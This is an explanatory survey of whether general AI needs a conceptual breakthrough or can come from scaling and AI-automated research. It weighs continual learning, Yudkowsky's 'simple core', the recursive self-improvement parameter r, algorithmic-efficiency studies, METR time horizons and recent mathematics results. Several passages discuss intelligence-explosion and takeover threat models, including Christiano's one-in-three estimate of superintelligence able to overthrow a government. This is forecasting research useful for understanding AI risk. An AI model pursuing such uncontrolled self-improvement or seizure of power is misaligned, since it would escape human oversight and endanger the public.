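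Brown University (2026) summarises LeCun's view of language models as "essentially a dead end", but he doesn't expect a sudden leap when the right method arrives. In the 2024 interview he said that general AI will not be an event in which somebody discovers the secret and switches on a machine. He expects systems to learn how the world works from video, then to acquire better memory and planning, with each step taking years. The need for a breakthrough doesn't imply a jump in capability, because a new method can start out worse than the old one and improve slowly, or, like the transformer, show its full advantage only as budgets grow.

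Whether general AI needs a decisive breakthrough depends partly on how many separate problems remain. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six, including data efficiency, reliability and learning from video, and asserts that language models have made no progress on any of them. That assertion is hard to maintain after Astra's results. If the six problems are separate, researchers will probably solve them at different times, and capability will rise in steps. A jump is more likely if all six stem from one underlying problem.

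### Learning on the job, and Patel's change of mind

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, is the most popular candidate for that one problem. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can use information from the current conversation, but afterwards it keeps only the notes that it or its software has saved.

Patel made the case in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his show, and rated them five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts. The models never improved the way his human editors did. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became. Patel thought that if AI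 progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that this is a difference of degree. People at work notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, which resembles the reinforcement learning developers already use, in which a model tries a task and changes according to its score. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both weaknesses are shrinking. Another reply, from someone who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, described how developers could reach learning on the job gradually, by retraining a model on its latest work every week and eventually every day.

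Patel himself expected the solution to come gradually. He thought that models that really learned on the job would be worth vastly more, because thousands of copies could do different jobs and pool what they learned. But he expected companies to release a broken early version first. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years after that, with rivals copying each advance. In the same essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he noted that companies were paying to train models to use one piece of software after another. He argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that general AI was not close if they wouldn't.

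On 13 November 2026, Patel changed his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Patel still thought continual learning was important. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that models were still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. But he had changed his mind about who would fix this. He now expects AI systems to do the research, and to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

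Patel's main evidence is mathematics, where models went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to a Millennium Prize problem three years later. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving things is only part of mathematics, and that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel accepts this, but thinks it matters less in AI research, where a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a change makes its models better. He adds that persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas can achieve a lot. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas says that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, and that by 2017 many researchers already knew its central mechanism, attention, was useful.

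This is a good argument if continual learning turns out to be another clever combination of known ideas. The record in mathematics is less encouraging if continual learning needs a concept that nobody has thought of, because Ord and Patel agree that coming up with new concepts is the part of mathematics where AI has shown the least ability.

### A compact algorithm for intelligence

In an older argument, Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim than Sutskever or LeCun. He holds that general intelligence rests on a fairly simple core, that systems without it are of limited use, and that a system with it could rapidly surpass human ability. If so, a small team could go from an unimpressive system to an overwhelmingly powerful one without the long series of good products that Christiano expects.

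Yudkowsky's main evidence, set out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and elsewhere, is human evolution. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six or seven million years ago, a short time for complicated new organs to evolve. Human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains and are only about three times as large. Yet people have gone far beyond the sticks that chimpanzees use to fish for termites, and have walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in a mind's design can immensely change its abilities. He also points out that further gains in intelligence did not take ever more evolutionary effort, as they would have if intelligence had steeply diminishing returns.

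Christiano objects that evolution was not selecting for economic usefulness. Another weakness of the analogy is that much of the human advantage is cultural. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and causes. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about three-quarters right and the chimpanzees about a third. This suggests that early humans gained above all a better way of learning from one another, and that most of the difference in what the two species have achieved built up over thousands of generations.

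Quintin Pope developed this point in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Almost everything an animal learns in its lifetime dies with it. Once people could pass knowledge on, it accumulated thousands of times faster than genes change, which made human progress look sudden on an evolutionary timescale. AI developers don't have a comparable bottleneck to remove, because they already train models on humanity's accumulated writing. There could be another bottleneck, and models' inability to retain what they learn on the job looks like one. If so, the analogy supports the case for continual learning more than the case for a simple core.

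Evolution can even serve as an argument for scaling. In 2009 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel showed that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. If our brain is essentially a larger version of an ordinary primate's, the leap to human intelligence came from adding more neurons of the same kind.

Yudkowsky's second piece of evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design and learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules of Go. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This shows that a compact method can surpass a great deal of human knowledge. However, unlike running a business, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of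 games against itself.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain to make AI safe, gives the most detailed recent defence of the idea of a simple core in *Foom & Doom* (2025). The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has a broadly similar structure throughout. It learns languages, physics and how to found companies, and evolution could not have prepared it for most of these. Byrnes infers that the cortex runs a general learning algorithm simple enough for people to discover. He doesn't think that language models have this algorithm or that scaling will give it to them.

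Byrnes also answers the gradualists' claim that a slightly worse system should come first and be valuable. He argues that language models were useful early because they imitate what people have written. A system that works things out for itself can't rely on imitation, so it may do nothing of commercial interest until nearly all of it works. He guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the first version that looks at all impressive from superintelligence.

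There may already be enough compute for such a leap. Greenblatt puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, and wrote in 2025 that developers would soon train models with 10^27, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. If someone found a method that learned as efficiently as a person and used no more computation than a brain, developers could use existing data centres to build a system far beyond human ability almost at once. Researchers call this unused compute an overhang. Greenblatt sees the size of the leap as a reason to expect that developers will automate AI research before they match the efficiency of human learning. Sutskever mentions that neurons may compute more than people think, which would make the overhang smaller.

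The history of AI fits Byrnes's view that important ideas need little equipment much better than his view that they can quickly be made to work well. Sutskever notes that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, used two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. But making ideas work well has taken much longer than having them. Patel pointed out in the interview that people were convinced of the transformer's value only as they tested it at larger and larger scales. Training models to reason by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and code sounds simple, but OpenAI didn't release a model built that way until about a year and a half after GPT-4. Byrnes would say that these examples all come from the wrong family of methods. That could be true, but then the brain is the only evidence for the estimate of 0 to 30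 person-years, and nobody has yet turned the brain's example into a working design.

The company that makes the breakthrough might not keep its lead for long. Sutskever expects that when one company shows a system that learns like a person, its rivals won't immediately know how it works, but they will know that it can be done and will start looking for the method.

### AI that speeds up AI research

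An acceleration could also come out of perfectly ordinary methods. Suppose AI systems become able to do all the work of AI researchers. They improve the software, the improved software does research faster, and so on, while the number of chips stays the same. Whether this loop gathers speed or fades depends on a quantity usually written as r:

r = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort

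Software efficiency means how much useful AI work a given amount of compute can do, and cumulative research effort means all the research done on the problem so far. If the effort doubles and efficiency rises fourfold (two doublings), r is 2.

Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before. These two effects cancel when r is 1. When r is higher, the workforce grows faster than the workload.

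Suppose r = 2, past effort is one unit, and the workforce does one unit a year. In the first round, the workforce adds one unit in 12 months, which doubles total effort. Efficiency rises fourfold, and so does the workforce. The second round needs two units, which take six months at four units a year. The workforce is then 16 times its original size, so the four units needed for the third round take three months. The table repeats this calculation for other values. For simplicity, the workforce grows only at the end of each round.

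| r | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rise in efficiency over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 5 times |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 12 times |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 64 times |

An r of 1.2 speeds up progress so gently that the first few rounds would be hard to distinguish from steady growth, even though an r above 1 is often treated as the line between safety and explosion. Automating research could matter more than r at first, because it might suddenly multiply the research workforce.

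Nobody knows r well. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated it from the history of several kinds of software, and got about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, with wide margins of error. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), with a middle value of about 1.2. It estimated about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

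The most serious objection is that research also needs compute for experiments. Patel cites public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments in 2025, which it would be unlikely to spend if more thinking worked just as well. If new AI researchers all have to wait for the same chips, doubling their number might raise research output by only 41%. With r at 1.2, the three rounds would then take 12, 15.8 and 20.9 months, so progress would slow down. Under this assumption, progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

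Forethought answers that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that better researchers choose more informative experiments. The data can't yet settle the matter. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied how easily researchers could substitute for compute at four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers could do so quite easily. In another, which allowed for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the largest scale, they could hardly do so at all. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grew with compute is a further reason for caution, since a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would not see such gains grow.

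Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who earlier worked on Epoch AI's estimates of r, debated the question in November 2026 with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that within three years the loop would run through many orders of magnitude and yield about ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing huge amounts of data will then "melt away". Erdil is the sceptic, but his figure is close to the 20% that Forethought gave for ten years of progress in one year, even though Forethought assumed that full automation had already happened.

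Patel reports that the evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of Anthropic's own use of AI. This is strong evidence that AI helps with research, but it doesn't measure r, because Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering within a few years and that this will make experiments far easier, but he doubts that it will make the models very different in nature.

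Christiano's latest forecast shows how different this argument is from the one about a simple core. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). This is consistent with his gradualism, because he has long expected AI to speed up research in stages. Companies would have products to sell at every stage, though by the end they might have only months to sell each one.

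### Scaling alone, or a few more advances

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the premise that something essential is missing. In a 2017 internal essay, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, chiefly compute, plenty of varied data, long enough training and a goal the model can keep learning from as it grows. He has defended that claim ever since. When Patel pressed him about continual learning in February 2026, Amodei suggested that it might not be a barrier, because broad training and a long working memory could cover most of what people learn on the job.

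A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site proposed testing this by checking whether models trained in a greater variety of environments learn new tasks faster after release, without further training. If they do, and the effect grows with the variety, then the training that Patel called pointless is a route to continual learning. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games is some evidence for this, although a single model can't show a trend.

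Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes a position between Amodei's and LeCun's. He wants to push scaling as far as it will go because he thinks it will be at least a large part of general AI and could be all of it. In early 2026 he repeated his guess that one or two more big advances are needed, in areas such as continual learning, memory, planning and world models. He gave general AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

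Hassabis has compared the advances he has in mind to the transformer. The transformer was equivalent to only a few years of ordinary progress in methods when it appeared, according to the estimates given earlier. One or two more ideas of that size would be breakthroughs in the sense that general AI would arrive later without them. But they needn't interrupt product sales, and a company already earning money from its models would be well placed to fund the search for them.

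## What the record of AI progress shows

Hassabis forecasts one or two more ideas like the transformer, and past progress may indicate how much developers need them. If a handful of such ideas produced most of the progress so far, years of refinement may be a poor substitute for the next one. If progress came mainly from small changes and larger budgets, developers may be able to go a long way without another.

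### Where the efficiency gains came from

To find out how much individual improvements matter, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a sensible range. Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed, and some made almost no difference.

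The improvements also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, would make the modern design 21.7 times as efficient as the old one. When the researchers tested all the changes together, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even after including published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the total for small models was below 100, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000.

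Scale seems to account for most of the difference. As described earlier, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the training budget. The benefit of correcting the balance between model size and data also grew with the budget, because the original advice was nearly right for small models. That advice came from a 2020 OpenAI study led by Jared Kaplan. In that study, Kaplan's team advised developers with ten times the compute to use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

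These gains multiply, so they are easiest to compare in doublings. The table extends Gundlach and colleagues' results to a typical 2023 training budget.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Doublings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
| Refinements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |
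| All together | about 3,360 times | 11.7 | 100% |

The transformer's share is much larger here than the earlier estimate of one-fifth to two-fifths, which counted only its advantage when it was new. Even if the total gain was 22,000-fold, a 352-fold gain would be 59% of the doublings. These shares rest on the same long extrapolation as the earlier figures. A better-tuned LSTM might also do better, since few people have worked on scaling LSTMs.

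Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods has been more uneven than smooth curves suggest, and that future progress may depend on new architectures. This is probably the best evidence in the record for people who expect a breakthrough. But the transformer's benefit built up gradually. By these estimates, its advantage grew by about 29% a year between 2017 and 2023 because developers could afford larger training runs. Someone who trained only tiny models would have seen methods improve about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement the researchers assume for chips.

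A great idea may be of little use to a laboratory that can't pay to scale it up. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. The missing idea for general AI could be one that has already been published but that nobody has tested with enough compute. Finding it would require a lot of money as well as insight.

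*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation for it. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large budgets precisely because budgets were growing. If so, they might have found different methods had compute stayed fixed. The paper also gives an extreme model of what happens if they could not have done so:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. While A is below T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, improving the algorithms further doesn't raise capability until training compute increases.

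The measured pace of progress in methods depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer of the same size.

This problem is smaller if companies compare each model with the one just before it. Tom Davidson of Forethought gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tested both sets of methods at the 2025 budget of 10^25, the gain might be 2.5 times, so the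 larger budget inflates the estimate, but not hugely.

Recent estimates of progress are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, compared with 2.1-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Gundlach and colleagues studied how well models predict text, using data up to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues started from test performance, which also reflects training done after a model has learned to predict text.

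Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. His article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), is a reply to an OpenAI proposal for limiting capability. It also states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including the training after the prediction stage, and that many took considerably fewer (quoted in backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's very largest models could still have used more. For comparison, outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

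Kaplan's statement seems to conflict with the finding that better methods need larger budgets. Developers also found other ways to improve models, which probably explains much of the apparent conflict. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss after the prediction stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The difference came from Anthropic's work after that stage, above all reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues did not cover this later work.

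Neither Kaplan nor Ho and colleagues settle whether the recent gains came from a few ideas or from many, since "algorithmic progress" includes both. Their figures also leave out the compute laboratories used in experiments to find the new methods. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so progress may still be expensive even when final training runs are cheap.

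### METR's time horizon

Most tests can't show whether AI capability has risen smoothly over several years, because models soon get nearly everything right. METR therefore measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

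chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how long a model can work or the length of task it can do reliably.

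METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and provides the early values in the table below. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR. METR revised its measure again in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new result, citing The Information.

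| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every 196 days. METR found a doubling time of 131 days using only models since 2023, and 89 days using only those since 2024. The November figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Progress has therefore sped up, but Astra is not far from the recent trend. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about 2.9 times in the nine months between Opus 4.5 and Astra, or about once every three months.

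In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By early March she thought this was much too conservative. Her error was mostly in relying on the doubling time of the previous six years, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised that estimate only slightly in case the more recent speed-up was real.

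The exact time horizons are less reliable than their rate of growth. In METR's January set, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR estimated the times for the rest. There were so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with more uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error in human times as large as the ordinary difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

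A more serious problem is that a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

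Models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the horizon probably rose faster than ability in those years. But the horizon kept growing rapidly on the harder stretch. In the 18 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from one hour to about 40, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

The trend also mostly covers work that a computer can check. METR's new set includes tasks that require judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation for METR's own research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, at "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it. Sutskever and others who think that models generalise poorly would expect models to do worse on tasks like these.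 However, the improvement over the year looks more like slow progress than like an ability that cannot improve without a new idea. The set has few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to conclude more.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap is very large in ordinary work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' tasks. The length of task that models complete 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as high. He also finds that this length grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than METR's trend implies.

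Naam's comparison is less direct than it looks, because he inferred the models' METR horizons from another index instead of using METR's own measurements. Employees may also give AI the tasks they find hardest, or tasks that nobody could complete. Even if these problems distorted the comparison several times over, a large gap would remain. This kind of data is probably more useful than METR's chart for forecasting sales, since customers' work is mostly messy too.

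### Epoch's index and the effect of reasoning models

Epoch AI avoids the problem of tests becoming too easy by combining many of them. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses the method of Ho and colleagues' paper, which comes from the statistics of school examinations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the basic formula, here for its own index of mathematics tests:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

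Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a value a that measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The computer chooses the values that best fit all the results together. Two models' scores can then be compared even if the models never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Gemini 3 Pro reached about 154 in November 2025.

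In April 2026 Epoch checked whether progress had sped up on four measures: its general index, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and tested how well each one predicted the later ones. On the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. (For METR's horizon, a straight line means steady doubling, because Epoch used a logarithmic scale.)

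WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their training at such conditions. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Progress may have sped up less in other fields.

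Another Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimates that progress on its general index sped up by 90% starting in April 2024, and progress on METR's measure by 40% starting in October 2024.

The introduction of reasoning models is the best case in the recent record of an idea that changed the trend. It resembles a pattern in AI Impacts' survey, where changes in the rate of progress often coincided with jumps. But this jump was small, a year or two of progress at most by the formula used for chess. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, had about the same loss after the prediction stage. According to oaoage, they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic's best models were gaining about 13.6 points a year up to early 2026, so the difference of 15.5 points equals a little over a year of progress at that pace, and perhaps two years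 at the slower pace before reasoning models. The two models were released about seven months apart.

It is less clear whether there has been another break since then. Patel cites METR's investigation of Anthropic for the claim that progress had doubled in speed. The investigation used Anthropic's index to compare the year to October 2026 with the year before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, because METR attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI's help with research. METR's reasons for that attribution are not public, and its report says that the redacted material included most of the evidence its investigators found most informative.

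A less dramatic explanation, from the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI. The 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and no change is visible in Anthropic's models at that time. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving at about four times the original rate. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its speed once.

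This explanation fits the public scores well, but ruling out the other one would require the redacted evidence. The difference matters for the dispute because a one-time change from a new method should wear off or level out, while help from AI could keep growing. A few more months of data from both companies should make the two easier to tell apart.

Among individual models of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest candidate for a jump. Anthropic placed it 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models, or about five months of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reaches a similar figure. Anthropic later released Claude Opus 4.7, which was less capable than Mythos and only one point above the same trend. These gains are all far smaller than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a "substantial" jump, although a normal year of progress in AI now brings far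 more improvement than it did in most of the technologies AI Impacts surveyed.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought much larger reinforcement learning runs might give models an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was less than half that. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps.

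All of these curves are limited as evidence, because a point on an AI test has no fixed meaning. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts it with a degree Celsius, which is always roughly the same amount of heat. Stretching the upper part of Epoch's scale could turn a straight line into a steeply accelerating curve, and compressing it could produce a plateau. The curves can still show whether people who knew the earlier results could have predicted the later ones, which is what matters to a company planning its next product. Those people could not have predicted the change of slope for reasoning models, but after it the trend again became a fairly good guide.

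### Whether abilities emerge suddenly

An index could hide sudden changes in particular abilities, because some abilities may appear while others don't improve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 solved almost no problems in a test of three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, after which performance rose sharply.

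Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp rise usually came from the scoring. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for partly correct answers. When they gave GPT-3's arithmetic credit for each correct digit, the curve became smooth. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

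If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of success is the same and independent at each step, then its chance of completing the task is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If accuracy per step rises by ten percentage points with each new model, the first three models look useless on a task with many steps, and the next two look like the start of a breakthrough. Measuring accuracy on single steps would show equal gains throughout.

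This weakens the case for hidden thresholds inside the models, but the strict scoring rule is often the right one. A customer who wants a sum done has no use for an answer with four correct digits out of five. Schaeffer and colleagues showed, in effect, that ability can rise smoothly while usefulness jumps. The range of early aircraft likewise grew gradually until one could cross the Atlantic. Wei and colleagues had already noted that the models' predictions were improving before their answers became correct.

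Some thresholds remain even with partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even under smoother scoring rules. But developers could see the loss falling all along. The dispute was about increasing the size of models trained in much the same way, so it doesn't show whether a completely different method would bring a jump.

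The same arithmetic helps to explain METR's curve. Under these simple assumptions, a model with 90% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of six or seven steps, one with 95% about 13 or 14, and one with 99% about 69. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. Steady exponential growth in the horizon could therefore reflect ordinary improvements in reliability. Models that correct their own errors will do better than this, as with LeCun's calculation about errors building up.

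### Mathematics as a test

Forecasts are better evidence than explanations made afterwards, and the gradualists and their critics have at least one on record. In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something they disagreed on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the best school pupils from about a hundred countries have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. They each estimated the chance that, by the 2025 contest, someone would build an AI that could win a gold medal under similar conditions. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

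In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Both systems worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. The contest's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's.

Yudkowsky was closer, but neither had thought the result likely. He had given it at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result should at least double the odds someone gives his view over Christiano's. A person who began at 50–50 should move to about 67–33 in Yudkowsky's favour. If AI had failed to win gold, the same person should have moved only to about 52–48 in Christiano's favour. The result is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but it can't settle a dispute about the whole course of AI.

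It is also not clear that the disagreement was about suddenness. In 2021 Christiano looked at how far AI was from an Olympiad medal and thought the remaining progress would take longer than it did. That error does not show that progress was discontinuous. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 28 points, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. So a slightly worse system did exist a year before the gold medals, as Christiano's general view implies.

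The problems that AI solved in 2026 were much harder. The Navier–Stokes result, which OpenAI published on 8 September, took about 10,000 AI agents, according to Live Science (2026). It showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. By the end of November, AI had also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. AI had advanced from school contests to such problems in little over a year.

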